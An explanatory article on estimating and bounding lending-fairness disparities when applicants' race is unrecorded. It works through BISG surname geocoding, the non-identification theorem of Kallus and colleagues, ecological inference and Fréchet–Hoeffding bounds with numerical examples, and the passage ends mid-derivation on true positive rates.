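# Measuring and enforcing fairness when the protected attribute is missing: combining two datasets with the law of total probability

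## What is the problem, and what do the two datasets contain?

Audits of algorithmic fairness compare the decisions that different groups of people receive, such as a lender's approval rates for Black and white applicants. Auditors therefore need to know each person's group, but many organisations don't record it. A typical lender has its applicants' surnames, postcodes and finances, and its own decisions, but not the applicants' race. A census office has tables that link race to surname and place of residence, but they contain nothing about loans. Estimating the racial gap in approvals from these two sources is a problem of data combination, which Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) formalised in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*.

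### Why the attribute is missing

In US consumer credit, the protected attribute is missing mainly for legal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. The current text of the regulation's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction. The ban covers car loans, credit cards and student loans.

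One exception lets a lender ask in order to test its own compliance, provided it tells applicants why it is asking and that they need not answer. NCRC, a US coalition for community lending, argued in its 2022 *Statement on the Need for an Interpretive Rule* that collecting race for these self-tests would let lenders check proxy methods against their own borrowers. Small-business credit has its own rule for collecting the race, ethnicity and sex of a firm's principal owners, with a compliance date of 1 January 2028 according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. The ban on asking remains in place after a larger change to Regulation B, the removal of liability for neutral policies with unequal effects, which Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* dates to July 2026.

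For mortgages, by contrast, the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to request the ethnicity, race and sex of anyone applying for a loan to buy or refinance a main home. If the applicant declines, the lender must record all three, as far as possible, "on the basis of visual observation or surname". Some of the race data in mortgage files is therefore a loan officer's guess. The files are still the best test bed in the field, because a researcher can hide the race column, estimate a disparity without it and compare the result with the disparity in the recorded data. The CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* announced loan-level records from about 4,768 lenders.

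Outside US credit, the obstacles vary more. In their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note that the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. American health plans lack race data on most of their members, which Kallus and colleagues attribute to the cost of collection and to people's fear that an answer will count against them. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) adds inconsistent records to these obstacles and points out that in some settings data are missing more often for one group than for another. Outside auditors may have less data than the lender. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) describe a situation where the auditor often sees only a model's predictions, because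 privacy rules stop the bank from sharing its files.

### Notation

Five symbols cover the whole problem.

| Symbol | Name | Lending example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | protected attribute | race | auxiliary dataset only |
| Z | proxy variables | surname and postcode | both datasets |
| X | features | income, debts, credit history | main dataset only |
| Ŷ | decision | 1 = approved, 0 = refused | main dataset only |
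| Y | true outcome | 1 = would repay, 0 = would default | main dataset, if anywhere |

Small letters stand for particular values. Here a and b are two groups, of which a is generally better off, and z is one combination of surname and postcode. X and Z can overlap, since a lender may feed a postcode into its model. Kallus and colleagues define Y as whether an applicant would repay if the lender granted the loan. Their analysis assumes that Y is recorded for everyone in the main dataset. This is a strong assumption in credit, because a lender normally sees repayment only on loans it granted. It is milder in, for example, medical dosing, where the right dose eventually becomes known for most patients.

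### Three measures of disparity

Demographic disparity is the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions:

DD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The vertical bar means "given", so the first term is the approval rate within group a. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, DD is 15 percentage points.

True positive rate disparity is the same difference among people whose true outcome is positive:

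TPRD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

If the lender approves 80% of the white applicants who would repay and 72% of the Black applicants who would repay, TPRD is 8 percentage points.

Equalized odds is a stricter condition. In the definition that *Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2018) gives, the decision must be independent of the protected attribute once the true outcome is fixed:

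P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Groups must then have equal approval rates among those who would repay (the true positive rate, TPR) and also among those who would default (the false positive rate, FPR). Tomar turns the condition into a number by taking the worse of the two gaps, which for two groups is

EO = max { |TPR(a) − TPR(b)|, |FPR(a) − FPR(b)| }

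With the 8-point gap above, and approvals for 20% of white and 15% of Black applicants who would default, EO is 8 points.

One of these measures can show a disparity when the others show none. Suppose 80% of group a and 60% of group b would repay, and a lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. TPRD and EO are then zero, while DD is 20 percentage points. Which measure matters is a legal and ethical question that cannot be settled with data. DD can be computed from decisions and groups alone, whereas TPRD and EO also require Y.

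### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Withholding race from a lender does not deliver equality on any of the measures above, because other variables differ between groups. Wang and colleagues list this approach among the recognised notions of fairness as "fairness under unawareness", which counts a model as fair if it makes no explicit use of the protected attribute.

A lender that looks at nothing but postcode shows why. Say it approves 70% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% from the south, whatever their race, and that 80% of group a's applicants live in the north against 30% of group b's. The approval rates come out as

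group a: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%
group b: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 49%

DD is 15 points even though the rule doesn't use race. Real models use many features, and any that differ between groups can have the same effect. Kallus and colleagues observe that many of the disparities researchers have documented came from supposedly class-blind algorithms. Leaving race out of the data altogether also removes the means of finding such a gap.

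### Auditing a classifier and training one

An auditor takes the classifier, and therefore the column Ŷ, as given and tries to determine the value of a disparity measure such as DD, or the values it could have. Kallus and colleagues address only this task. They do not decide whether a measured disparity calls for a correction, which depends on the legal and ethical context.

Training is harder. The developer chooses the parameters θ of a classifier h(X; θ) so as to make prediction errors rare while keeping a disparity below some tolerance ε:

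minimise the prediction error of h(X; θ), subject to |DD(θ)| ≤ ε

Each change in θ changes the decisions and the disparity, so the developer needs a way to estimate DD for every classifier the search might reach. The data have nearly the same structure in both tasks. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses a learning dataset that contains X, Y and Z but mostly lacks the protected attribute A, and an auxiliary dataset that pairs Z with group membership. This pairing gives each person a probability of belonging to the group. The finished classifier need not take A as an input, since group membership is needed only for the constraint.

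### The law of total probability

The postcode calculation was an instance of a basic rule. If a set of cases covers every possibility without overlap, the overall probability of an event is the average of its probabilities within the cases, each weighted by how common the case is. For an event E and cases C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ:

P(E) = P(E | C₁) P(C₁) + P(E | C₂) P(C₂) + … + P(E | Cₙ) P(Cₙ)

The rule also holds within a subpopulation if every probability is conditioned on belonging to that subpopulation. In the postcode example, the subpopulation was a racial group, the event was approval, and the cases were north and south.

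One can also apply the rule with group membership as the event and decisions as the cases, and most of the methods for missing attributes do so. Take 1,000 applicants who share a postcode. The lender approves 600 and refuses 400. Group b makes up 20% of the approved (120 people) and 45% of the refused (180 people). Its share of the whole postcode must then be

0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.30

or 300 people in 1,000. In symbols, for one proxy value z:

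P(A = b | Z = z) = P(A = b | Ŷ = 1, Z = z) P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) + P(A = b | Ŷ = 0, Z = z) P(Ŷ = 0 | Z = z)

A lender can calculate the approval and refusal rates from its own files and get the 30% on the left from a census table, but neither source contains the 20% or the 45%. When the main dataset also holds Y, the sum has four terms, one for each combination of decision and outcome.

### The two datasets

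Kallus and colleagues use a primary, or main, dataset with rows of (Ŷ, Y, Z) and an auxiliary dataset with rows of (A, Z). They leave out the features X because an auditor who already has the decisions does not need the inputs. In their example, the primary dataset records that an applicant named Jones in ZIP code 94122 got a loan and defaulted. In the auxiliary dataset, people named Jones in 94122 are 47% white and 31% Asian or Pacific Islander, with the rest in other groups, but nothing links the borrower to any individual in the census.

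Proxies can also be variables other than names and places, such as occupation. In the running example of Ramineni and colleagues, a bank has data on savings and occupation, and a public census table cross-tabulates occupation with ethnicity. Occupation is the only variable in both datasets. To get the approval rate for an ethnic group, the bank would average its model's decisions over the combinations of savings and occupation in that group, weighting each combination by its share of the group. This is again the law of total probability. But the census table doesn't include savings and the bank's data doesn't include ethnicity, so neither dataset gives those weights.

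The basic assumption is that both datasets are random samples from a single population with joint distribution P(A, Ŷ, Y, Z). The main dataset gives the marginal P(Ŷ, Y, Z), which is the joint distribution with A summed out, and the auxiliary dataset gives the marginal P(A, Z). No identifier, such as a social security number, links people across the two datasets. Such a link would solve the problem, because A would then become another column of the main dataset.

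An analyst can check part of this assumption. If the samples come from one population, the proxy variables must have the same distribution in both, which the analyst can check by comparing them directly. The distributions will often differ, because borrowers are rarely a cross-section of the country. But Kallus and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough for their bounds: P(A | Z), the share of each group within each proxy value, is the same in the census as among applicants. Ramineni and colleagues also relax the requirement, keeping the public table intact and taking from the bank only how savings vary within each occupation.

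A lender that draws most of its customers from three postcodes still satisfies the weaker condition if the applicants from each postcode have the same racial mix as its residents. The condition fails if Black residents of a postcode apply less often than their white neighbours, and the lender cannot detect this from its own data, which does not include applicants' race.

### BISG, the standard auxiliary model

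For race in the United States, the usual way to obtain P(A | Z) is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues proposed in 2009. Surnames help predict race because they cluster by group, though unevenly. According to the Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), 91% of people named Garcia in the 2020 census identified as Hispanic. The ten most common Hispanic surnames cover 14.2% of the Hispanic population, while the ten most common surnames among people who gave white as their only race cover 4.4% of that group.

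The difficulty is that the public tables come separately. The Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) counts surnames by race for the nation as a whole, and other census tables count race by neighbourhood, but there is no public table of race by surname and neighbourhood together. BISG fills the gap with Bayes' theorem. For surname s, place g and race r:

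P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / [ sum over all races r′ of P(r′ | s) P(g | r′) ]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of that race's national population who live in place g. The denominator uses the law of total probability again to add up the chance of living in g over all the races a person with surname s might be.

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) works through the example of someone named Smith in California. Nationally, 22.22% of Smiths are Black, and 6.03% of Black Americans live in California. Multiplying these shares gives 0.0134. Dividing that by the sum of the corresponding products for all six racial and ethnic categories, about 0.0806, gives a 16.61% probability that this Smith is Black. The probability falls from 22.22% because a smaller share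 of Black Americans than of Americans in general live in California. The probability that this Smith is Hispanic rises from 1.56% to 5.37% because a larger share of Hispanic Americans live there. In practice, the CFPB used much smaller areas than states, down to the census block group when it could place an address exactly.

This soft group assignment gives each person a probability for every group instead of one label. The probabilities reflect how much more a surname like Garcia reveals about group membership than one like Smith. They are less reliable for people with rare names. The surname file in the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* has 156,621 entries but leaves out names with fewer than 100 bearers. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) point out in *ℓBISG* that standard BISG can use only place of residence for people with those names.

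The formula also assumes that surname and residence are independent given race. Without this assumption, the correct term would be P(g | r, s), the probability that a person of race r with surname s lives in g, which no public table gives. The CFPB's example of a violation is a neighbourhood where Black people named Jones are more likely to live than either Black people or people named Jones in general. Violations seem more likely in immigrant communities, since families from one region may share surnames and live on the same streets, while the census puts them in a much broader category.

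Mortgage data offer a rough test of the whole method. If census-based probabilities suit the applicants, their sum over all applicants should be close to the recorded number in each group. Among 190,435 mortgage applicants, the CFPB's probabilities summed to 11,516 Hispanic people, about 4% more than the 11,073 on record, and 14,262 Black people, about 20% more than the 11,871 on record. The CFPB suggested that the Hispanic overestimate may come from using the general population to describe mortgage applicants, who are disproportionately white. That seems plausible for the larger error too, although the sums cannot distinguish a difference in populations from a failure of BISG's own assumption.

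Even if the probabilities were accurate, they would describe only A and Z, and disparity estimates that rely on them can be badly biased. BISG gives all applicants named Smith in one neighbourhood the same probability of being Black, whether the lender approved or refused them.

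## Why can two datasets fail to settle whether a disparity exists?

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants from one postcode, 300 belonged to group b and the lender approved 600. Group b might have received 300 of those loans or none, and the two datasets would be the same either way.

### Identification and sampling error

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. Otherwise, two or more values would fit that data equally well. Sampling error is a separate problem, which shrinks as rows are added. With 500 applicants from a postcode, a lender can estimate its long-run approval rate there to within about 4 percentage points, and with 50,000 it can estimate the rate to within half a point, but neither sample includes anyone's race. Cho and Manski (2008) explain in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference* that identification problems come from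 the types of data available rather than the quantity, so they persist as samples grow.

*Linear Regressions with Combined Data* (D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel, 2024) combines 2,146,799 US patent applications, which carry the inventor's name but not race, with a census table of race by surname. It compares the approval rate of Black inventors with that of a reference group made up almost entirely of white inventors. The estimated range of possible differences is −72.9 to +36.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which adds sampling error, is −77.2 to +38.3. Sampling error accounts for about 7 of that interval's 116 points, so more applications could narrow it by only about 7 points.

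### An example with two areas

In a hypothetical city with two areas of equal population, the lender's files give the approval rate in each area, and the census gives the share of residents in group a.

| | Share in group a | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 80% | 70% |
| Area 2 | 20% | 40% |

Even if these figures have no sampling error and applicants have the same group mix as residents, the two datasets give only the row and column totals of a two-by-two table for 100 applicants in area 1.

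| Area 1 | Group a | Group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | ? | ? | 70 |
| Refused | ? | ? | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The top left cell counts the people in group a who were approved. It cannot exceed 70, because the lender approved only 70 people. It cannot be below 50, because at most 20 of those approvals went to group b, which has only 20 members. As a share of the area's population, the cell can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7.

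Once this cell is known, so are the others. If it is 60, then 20 members of group a did not get loans, 10 members of group b did, and 10 members of group b did not. The row and column totals give four equations for the four unknown cells, but one equation is redundant because the rows and the columns both add up to 100. That leaves three independent constraints on four unknowns, so one quantity is free. Area 2 also has one free quantity, the number of group a members with loans, which can be anything from 0 to 20. When the main dataset also records the true outcome Y, each area's table has four rows, one for each combination of decision and outcome. The table then has eight unknown cells and five independent constraints, which leaves three free quantities.

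A joint distribution that agrees with two known margins is called a coupling of them. For area 1, a coupling is any set of four non-negative numbers π that satisfies

π(a, approved) + π(b, approved) = 0.7
π(a, refused) + π(b, refused) = 0.3
π(a, approved) + π(a, refused) = 0.8
π(b, approved) + π(b, refused) = 0.2

Each line is an instance of the law of total probability. An auditor who knows only the margins has no basis for choosing one coupling over another, and whether there is a disparity can depend on that choice. Here are two ways to fill in the tables for the whole city, with 100 applicants from each area.

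| | City with no disparity | City with a disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Area 1, group a approved | 52 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Area 1, group b approved | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Area 2, group a approved | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Area 2, group b approved | 37 of 80 | 30 of 80 |
| Group a overall | 55% | 70% |
| Group b overall | 55% | 40% |
| Demographic disparity | 0 points | 30 points |

Both cities would produce the same two datasets. In the city with no disparity, the lender favours group b within each area, and this offsets group a's concentration in the area with more approvals. An auditor might reasonably find that pattern implausible, but the judgement would rest on knowledge of lenders from outside the two datasets.

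### The non-identification theorem

Kallus and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is the normal case. Their paper first circulated in May 2019 and appeared in *Management Science* in 2022. For two groups, the theorem states that demographic disparity (DD) is not identified if, for some positive share of people, the proxy value z satisfies both

0 < P(A = a | Z = z) < 1 and 0 < P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) < 1

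It is enough that some people live in places with both groups and both decisions. The condition for true positive rate disparity (TPRD) is that those places contain both groups and all four combinations of decision and true outcome. The theorem covers every pair of datasets that meets its condition, so it is a much stronger result than showing that awkward cases exist.

The proof swaps the group labels of an approved member of group b and a refused member of group a from the same area. The area still has the same number of people in each group and the same number of approvals, so neither dataset changes. But group a gains an approval and group b loses one, so with 100 people in each group, DD rises by 2 points. Fifteen such swaps, eight in area 1 and seven in area 2, turn the city with no disparity into the city with a 30-point disparity.

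The formal proof does the same with probabilities. Since the overall approval rate is known, DD depends on one unknown, the share q of the whole population that is both in group a and approved:

DD = [1 / P(A = a) + 1 / P(A = b)] × q − P(Ŷ = 1) / P(A = b)

In the example, each group is half the population and the lender approves 55% of applicants, so DD = 4q − 1.1. A q of 0.275 gives a DD of zero, and a q of 0.35 gives 30 points. Kallus and colleagues start from the coupling in which group and decision are unrelated within each proxy value, which always agrees with both margins. In area 1, it puts 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of people in the top left cell. Wherever both groups and both decisions occur, this value lies strictly inside the permitted interval, so they can add a small amount ε to the cell and adjust the other three to preserve the totals. This changes q and therefore DD. For TPRD, they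 move ε from group a's refused repayers to its approved repayers and do the reverse for group b. The number of repayers in each group stays the same, but the approval rate among repayers rises in group a and falls in group b.

The two datasets do determine DD if every proxy value fixes either the group or the decision, because no swap is then possible and only one coupling remains. If area 1 were entirely group a and area 2 entirely group b, DD would be 70% − 40% = 30 points. If the lender approved everyone in area 1 and nobody in area 2, the groups' approval rates would be 80% and 20%, and DD would be 60 points. Surnames and postcodes rarely come close to either extreme.

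For DD, the theorem and its converse together cover every case. Kallus and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient for the other measures too, but neither the theorem nor its converse covers some cases for TPRD. For example, if a lender has perfect foresight, TPRD is zero however the group labels are assigned, even if the proxies determine neither group nor decision. The theorem does not apply to this lender because two of the four combinations of decision and outcome never occur.

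In experiments by Ramineni and colleagues, the average fairness value over all joint distributions consistent with their data came close to the true value. That is encouraging for averaging as a rule of thumb, but it cannot be a general solution, because the two cities above would yield the same average, which can be right for at most one of them.

### Ecological inference and data combination

Political scientists have faced this problem for about a century as ecological inference, the attempt to learn how individuals behave from data on areas. Because ballots are secret, a researcher can find out how a precinct voted and its racial composition, but not how each racial group voted. Here the precinct is the proxy, race is the protected attribute and the vote corresponds to the lender's decision. Cho and Manski point out that each precinct supplies one equation and two unknowns, the levels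 of support for a candidate in two racial groups, so the unknowns outnumber the equations however many precincts are added. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) lists similar problems in economics and public health. It also traces awareness of the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of inferring individual relationships from aggregate ones, to W. S. Robinson's work in 1950.

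Duncan and Davis showed in 1953 that area totals can still rule out some values for a group's rate. Cho and Manski reproduce their example of the 409,853 employed women of Chicago in 1940, of whom 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. At least 6,073 domestic workers must have been white, because there were not enough nonwhite women to fill all the jobs. The share of white women in domestic service was therefore between 1.6% and 8.8%, while the share of nonwhite women could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

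Researchers who wanted a single number had to add assumptions, and the answer depended heavily on which ones they chose. Cho and Manski illustrate this with two precincts. One is 30% Black and votes 60% Democratic; the other is 44.9% Black and votes 51.3% Democratic. If each racial group votes the same way in both precincts, the constancy assumption Goodman analysed in 1953, then 19% of Black voters and 78% of white voters chose the Democrat. If the two groups instead vote alike within each precinct, Democratic support was 60% in both groups in the first precinct and 51.3% in both in the second, which also fits the totals. This second assumption is the voting version of conditional independence. The statistician David Freedman and his colleagues proposed it in 1991 to show how much assumptions matter, not as a serious method.

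In *Regressions, Short and Long* (2000; journal version 2002), the econometricians Cross and Manski generalized the problem beyond the two-by-two tables of earlier work. They supposed that a researcher knows how an outcome varies with x and how z varies with x, and wants the average outcome given x and z together. They worked out exactly which averages are possible when the outcome has finitely many values. They also showed that exclusion restrictions narrow the possibilities, in many cases to a single point. These restrictions assume that the outcome doesn't vary with certain characteristics once others are fixed. Molinari and Peski (2006), in *Generalization of a Result on "Regressions, Short and Long"*, extended the exact calculation to outcomes with infinitely many values.

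In *The Econometrics of Data Combination*, Ridder and Moffitt (2007) surveyed the wider field of merging samples. For two independent samples that share some variables, they covered bounds on the joint distribution, exclusion restrictions that narrow those bounds, and inference under conditional independence, which they called a strong assumption.

In *Identifying Treatment Effects Under Data Combination*, Fan, Sherman and Shum (2014) extended the analysis to causal effects. One of their examples is the effect of college on lifetime earnings, where one survey records earnings and another records the family and school factors that influence who attends. If a single dataset held all these variables, researchers could identify the average effect by making the usual assumption that attendance is unrelated to potential earnings once those factors are fixed. Fan and colleagues showed that this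 assumption is not enough when the variables are in separate datasets, and they derived the tightest possible bounds on the effect. Kallus and colleagues extended this work to fairness measures. TPRD needed new analysis because it is a difference of ratios with unknown quantities in both numerator and denominator.

### Would a very accurate predictor solve the problem?

The theorem shows only that more than one value of the disparity is possible. If a model could predict race correctly for nearly everyone, the range of possible values might be too small to matter. For instance, if area 1 in the example were 98% group a and area 2 were 2% group a, with the same approval rates as before, guessing people's group from their area would be right 98% of the time. DD would then have to lie between 26 and 34 points, so an auditor could be sure that a disparity exists and would know its rough size.

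Real proxies seldom reach that level. For inventors in North Carolina, D’Haultfoeuille and colleagues used individual voter registration records instead of the census table. With surnames alone, the difference for Black inventors could be anywhere from −59.3 to +32.7 points. Complete names narrowed the range to between −24.5 and +12.2, and adding city narrowed it to between −6.8 and −4.3. But complete names and city together identified a unique voter for 98% of the applications used, so the researchers had in effect linked the two datasets. They had also lost 37% of the original applications because these had no match in the voter file.

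Overall accuracy can also mislead when one group is small. Labelling every employed woman in 1940 Chicago as white would have been right 93% of the time, yet the totals are consistent with any rate of domestic service among nonwhite women. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (2021) uses two more informative measures, precision and recall, to bound the error in a disparity estimate. Precision is the share of people assigned to a group who belong to it. Recall is the share of the group's members whom the predictor identifies, which is zero for nonwhite women in the Chicago example. In that analysis, precision and recall matter more to the final error than correlations between the predictor's mistakes and people's outcomes.

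Those correlations can nevertheless ruin an estimate. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) proved in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* that the most accurate possible predictor of group membership can give the largest possible TPRD when the true value is zero. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants would default and 100 would repay, and the lender approves everyone who has a certain feature. Half the defaulters have the feature, and they are exactly the defaulters in group a. Among the repayers, the feature is unrelated to group, with 25 people in each of the four combinations. Guessing group a for everyone with the feature, and group b for everyone else, is right for 950 of the 1,000 people, but all 50 mistakes are among the repayers, the only people who count towards TPRD. All 50 repayers assigned to group a got loans and none of the 50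 assigned to group b did, so the estimated TPRD is 100 points. The lender actually approved half the repayers in each group, so the true TPRD is zero. Soft group assignment, with probabilities of 95% and 5%, still gives an estimate of 90 points.

Awasthi and colleagues also compared seven predictors of sex on UCI Adult, a standard public dataset for predicting income. The income classifier they were auditing had a true TPRD of 11.5 points. The least accurate predictor, correct for 82.7% of people, gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points. A support vector machine that was correct for 83.8% gave 20.5 points. The comparison shows that slightly higher accuracy is a poor reason to choose one predictor over another for an audit. It doesn't show that large gains in accuracy would be useless, because the seven accuracies lie within two percentage points of one another.

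## How does the law of total probability bound the disparity?

Two datasets usually limit a disparity to a range rather than determine it exactly. In the hypothetical city with two areas, given the margins, group a could have received between 50 and 70 loans in area 1 and between 0 and 20 in area 2. Adding up such limits over every proxy value gives the range of possible disparities. For two groups, an auditor could calculate this range with a formula in a spreadsheet. With more groups or extra assumptions, a computer has to search for the endpoints.

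### The unknown weights

Kallus and colleagues rewrite a group's approval rate so that everything unknown sits in one place. Let α stand for any group, and let

w(α | ŷ, z) = P(A = α | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = z)

be group α's share of the people who have proxy value z and received decision ŷ. The group's approval rate is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = α) = [ sum over z of P(Z = z) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) × w(α | 1, z) ] / P(A = α)

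The main dataset supplies the first two factors in the sum, and the auxiliary dataset supplies P(A = α), but neither supplies the weights w. In the version of the city with a 30-point disparity, 60 of the 70 approved applicants in area 1 belong to group a, so w(a | 1, area 1) is 60/70, or 0.86. In the version with no disparity, it is 52/70, or 0.74.

The weights must satisfy three conditions at every proxy value:

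- each weight lies between 0 and 1;
- the weights of all groups sum to 1 for each decision, so that w(a | ŷ, z) + w(b | ŷ, z) = 1 when there are two groups;
- w(α | 1, z) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) + w(α | 0, z) × P(Ŷ = 0 | Z = z) = P(A = α | Z = z).

The last of these is the law-of-total-probability constraint. A group's share among the approved and its share among the refused must average to its share in the census. For group a in area 1, it reads

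0.7 × w(a | 1, area 1) + 0.3 × w(a | 0, area 1) = 0.8

Since group a received between 50 and 70 of the 70 loans there, w(a | 1, area 1) must lie between 0.71 and 1.

Kallus and colleagues prove that weights satisfy these conditions if and only if they correspond to a joint distribution that agrees with both datasets. An auditor who searches over all such weights therefore finds exactly the disparities that are consistent with both datasets.

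### The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds

A general rule about overlapping events gives the limits on the weights directly. Suppose two events have probabilities p and r. The probability that both occur cannot exceed the smaller of p and r. It also cannot be less than p + r − 1, because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess. Therefore

max(0, p + r − 1) ≤ P(both events) ≤ min(p, r)

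These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, named after work by Wassily Hoeffding (1940) and Maurice Fréchet (1951). *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the idea to the logician George Boole in 1854. With p = 0.8 for membership of group a and r = 0.7 for approval, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.7, which match the 50 to 70 people in area 1.

Dividing the bounds by the probability of the decision turns them into limits on the weights:

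lowest w(α | ŷ, z) = max{ 0, 1 − [1 − P(A = α | Z = z)] / P(Ŷ = ŷ | Z = z) }
highest w(α | ŷ, z) = min{ 1, P(A = α | Z = z) / P(Ŷ = ŷ | Z = z) }

### The range for two groups

Putting these limits into the formula for the approval rate gives each group's lowest and highest possible rate:

lowest rate of α = [ sum over z of P(Z = z) × max{0, P(A = α | Z = z) + P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) − 1} ] / P(A = α)
highest rate of α = [ sum over z of P(Z = z) × min{P(A = α | Z = z), P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z)} ] / P(A = α)

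The range of possible values of demographic disparity (DD) runs

from (lowest rate of a − highest rate of b) to (highest rate of a − lowest rate of b)

For the two-area city, with 100 applicants in each area and 100 people in each group, the calculation is short.

| Approved applicants | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Group a, area 1 | 50 | 70 |
| Group a, area 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Group a's approval rate | 0.5 | 0.9 |
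| Group b, area 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Group b, area 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Group b's approval rate | 0.2 | 0.6 |

DD is at least 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.10 and at most 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70. The lender may have favoured group b by up to 10 percentage points or group a by up to 70 percentage points.

That range is wide, but applying the bounds in each area separately makes it less than half as wide as it would be without the proxy. An auditor who knew only that, citywide, half the applicants are in group a and 55% of applications were approved would get a range from −90 to +90 points.

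These bounds also work for decisions on a scale. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for the average of any outcome with a known minimum and maximum. Suppose a lender's interest rates always lie between 4% and 10%, and the average in an area that is 80% group a is 6%. Group a's average is 5% if everyone in group b pays 10%, and 6.5% if they all pay 4%, so it must lie between those two figures. Group b's average could be anything from 4% to 10%.

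### Why no tighter range is possible

Subtracting one group's highest possible rate from the other's lowest is valid only if both extremes can occur in the same city. For DD they can, because each approval in an area goes to a member of one group or the other, so the assignment that gives group a as many loans as possible also gives group b as few as possible.

| | Lowest disparity | Highest disparity |
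|---|---|---|
| Area 1, group a approved | 50 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Area 1, group b approved | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Area 2, group a approved | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Area 2, group b approved | 40 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Group a overall | 50% | 90% |
| Group b overall | 60% | 20% |
| Demographic disparity | −10 points | +70 points |

Both columns match the two datasets, with 70 approvals in area 1, 40 in area 2 and the census's group totals.

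The overall approval rate ties the two groups' rates together. By the law of total probability,

P(Ŷ = 1) = P(A = a) × (rate of a) + P(A = b) × (rate of b)

In the example this is 0.55 = 0.5 × (rate of a) + 0.5 × (rate of b), so group b's rate is 1.1 minus group a's. The two groups cannot both be at their lowest rates, 50% and 20%, because the lender would then have approved only 35% of applicants, not 55%.

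Every disparity between −10 and +70 points is also possible. The conditions on the weights are linear, so any blend of two valid sets of weights is also valid. Blending the two extreme cities in different proportions produces every value in the range. An equal blend gives group a 60 approvals in area 1 and 10 in area 2, which is the earlier city with a 30-point disparity.

Elzayn and colleagues call such an interval sharp, meaning that for every value in it, some joint distribution consistent with the observed data produces that value. Shrinking a sharp interval requires more informative data or a further assumption, and a better statistical method is not enough. The interval also doesn't assign probabilities to the values in it, so the fact that most of it lies above zero in the example does not make a disparity in favour of group a likely.

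### What makes the range wide

Some algebra on the bounds shows where the width comes from. At each proxy value, take the smallest of four shares: group a, group b, the approved and the refused. Call it m(z). Then

width of the DD range = [1 / P(A = a) + 1 / P(A = b)] × [ sum over z of P(Z = z) × m(z) ]

In area 1 the smallest share is group b's 20%, and in area 2 it is group a's 20%. The width is (2 + 2) × 0.2 = 0.8, or 80 percentage points.

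A finer proxy therefore narrows the bounds only where it predicts either the group or the decision well, which pushes one of the four shares towards zero.

Small groups widen the range. When group b is 5% of the population, the first factor is about 21, compared with 4 for two equal groups. The range is then about 21 points wide even if the smallest share averages only 1% across postcodes. This helps explain why *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) describes such bounds as generally wide, though they have the advantage of needing no assumptions about how the data arose.

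### True positive rates

For true positive rate disparity (TPRD), the weights have to distinguish outcomes as well as decisions:

w(α | ŷ, y, z) = P(A = α | Ŷ = ŷ, Y = y, Z = z)

The law-of-total-probability constraint now averages four weights instead of two. A harder complication is the denominator. The census gives the number of group a's members in an area, but not how many of them would repay. Write N for the share of the population made up of group α's approved repayers, and M for the share made up of its refused repayers. Both are unknown, and

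true positive rate of α = N / (N + M)

This fraction rises with N and falls with M. An auditor therefore finds group a's highest rate by setting a's weights to their upper limits among approved repayers and to their lower limits among refused repayers. Group b's weights are one minus group a's, so they take the opposite limits, which gives group b's lowest rate.

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds again supply the limits. For repayers who received decision ŷ,

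H(α, ŷ) = sum over z of P(Z = z) × min{P(A = α | Z = z), P(Ŷ = ŷ, Y = 1 | Z = z)}
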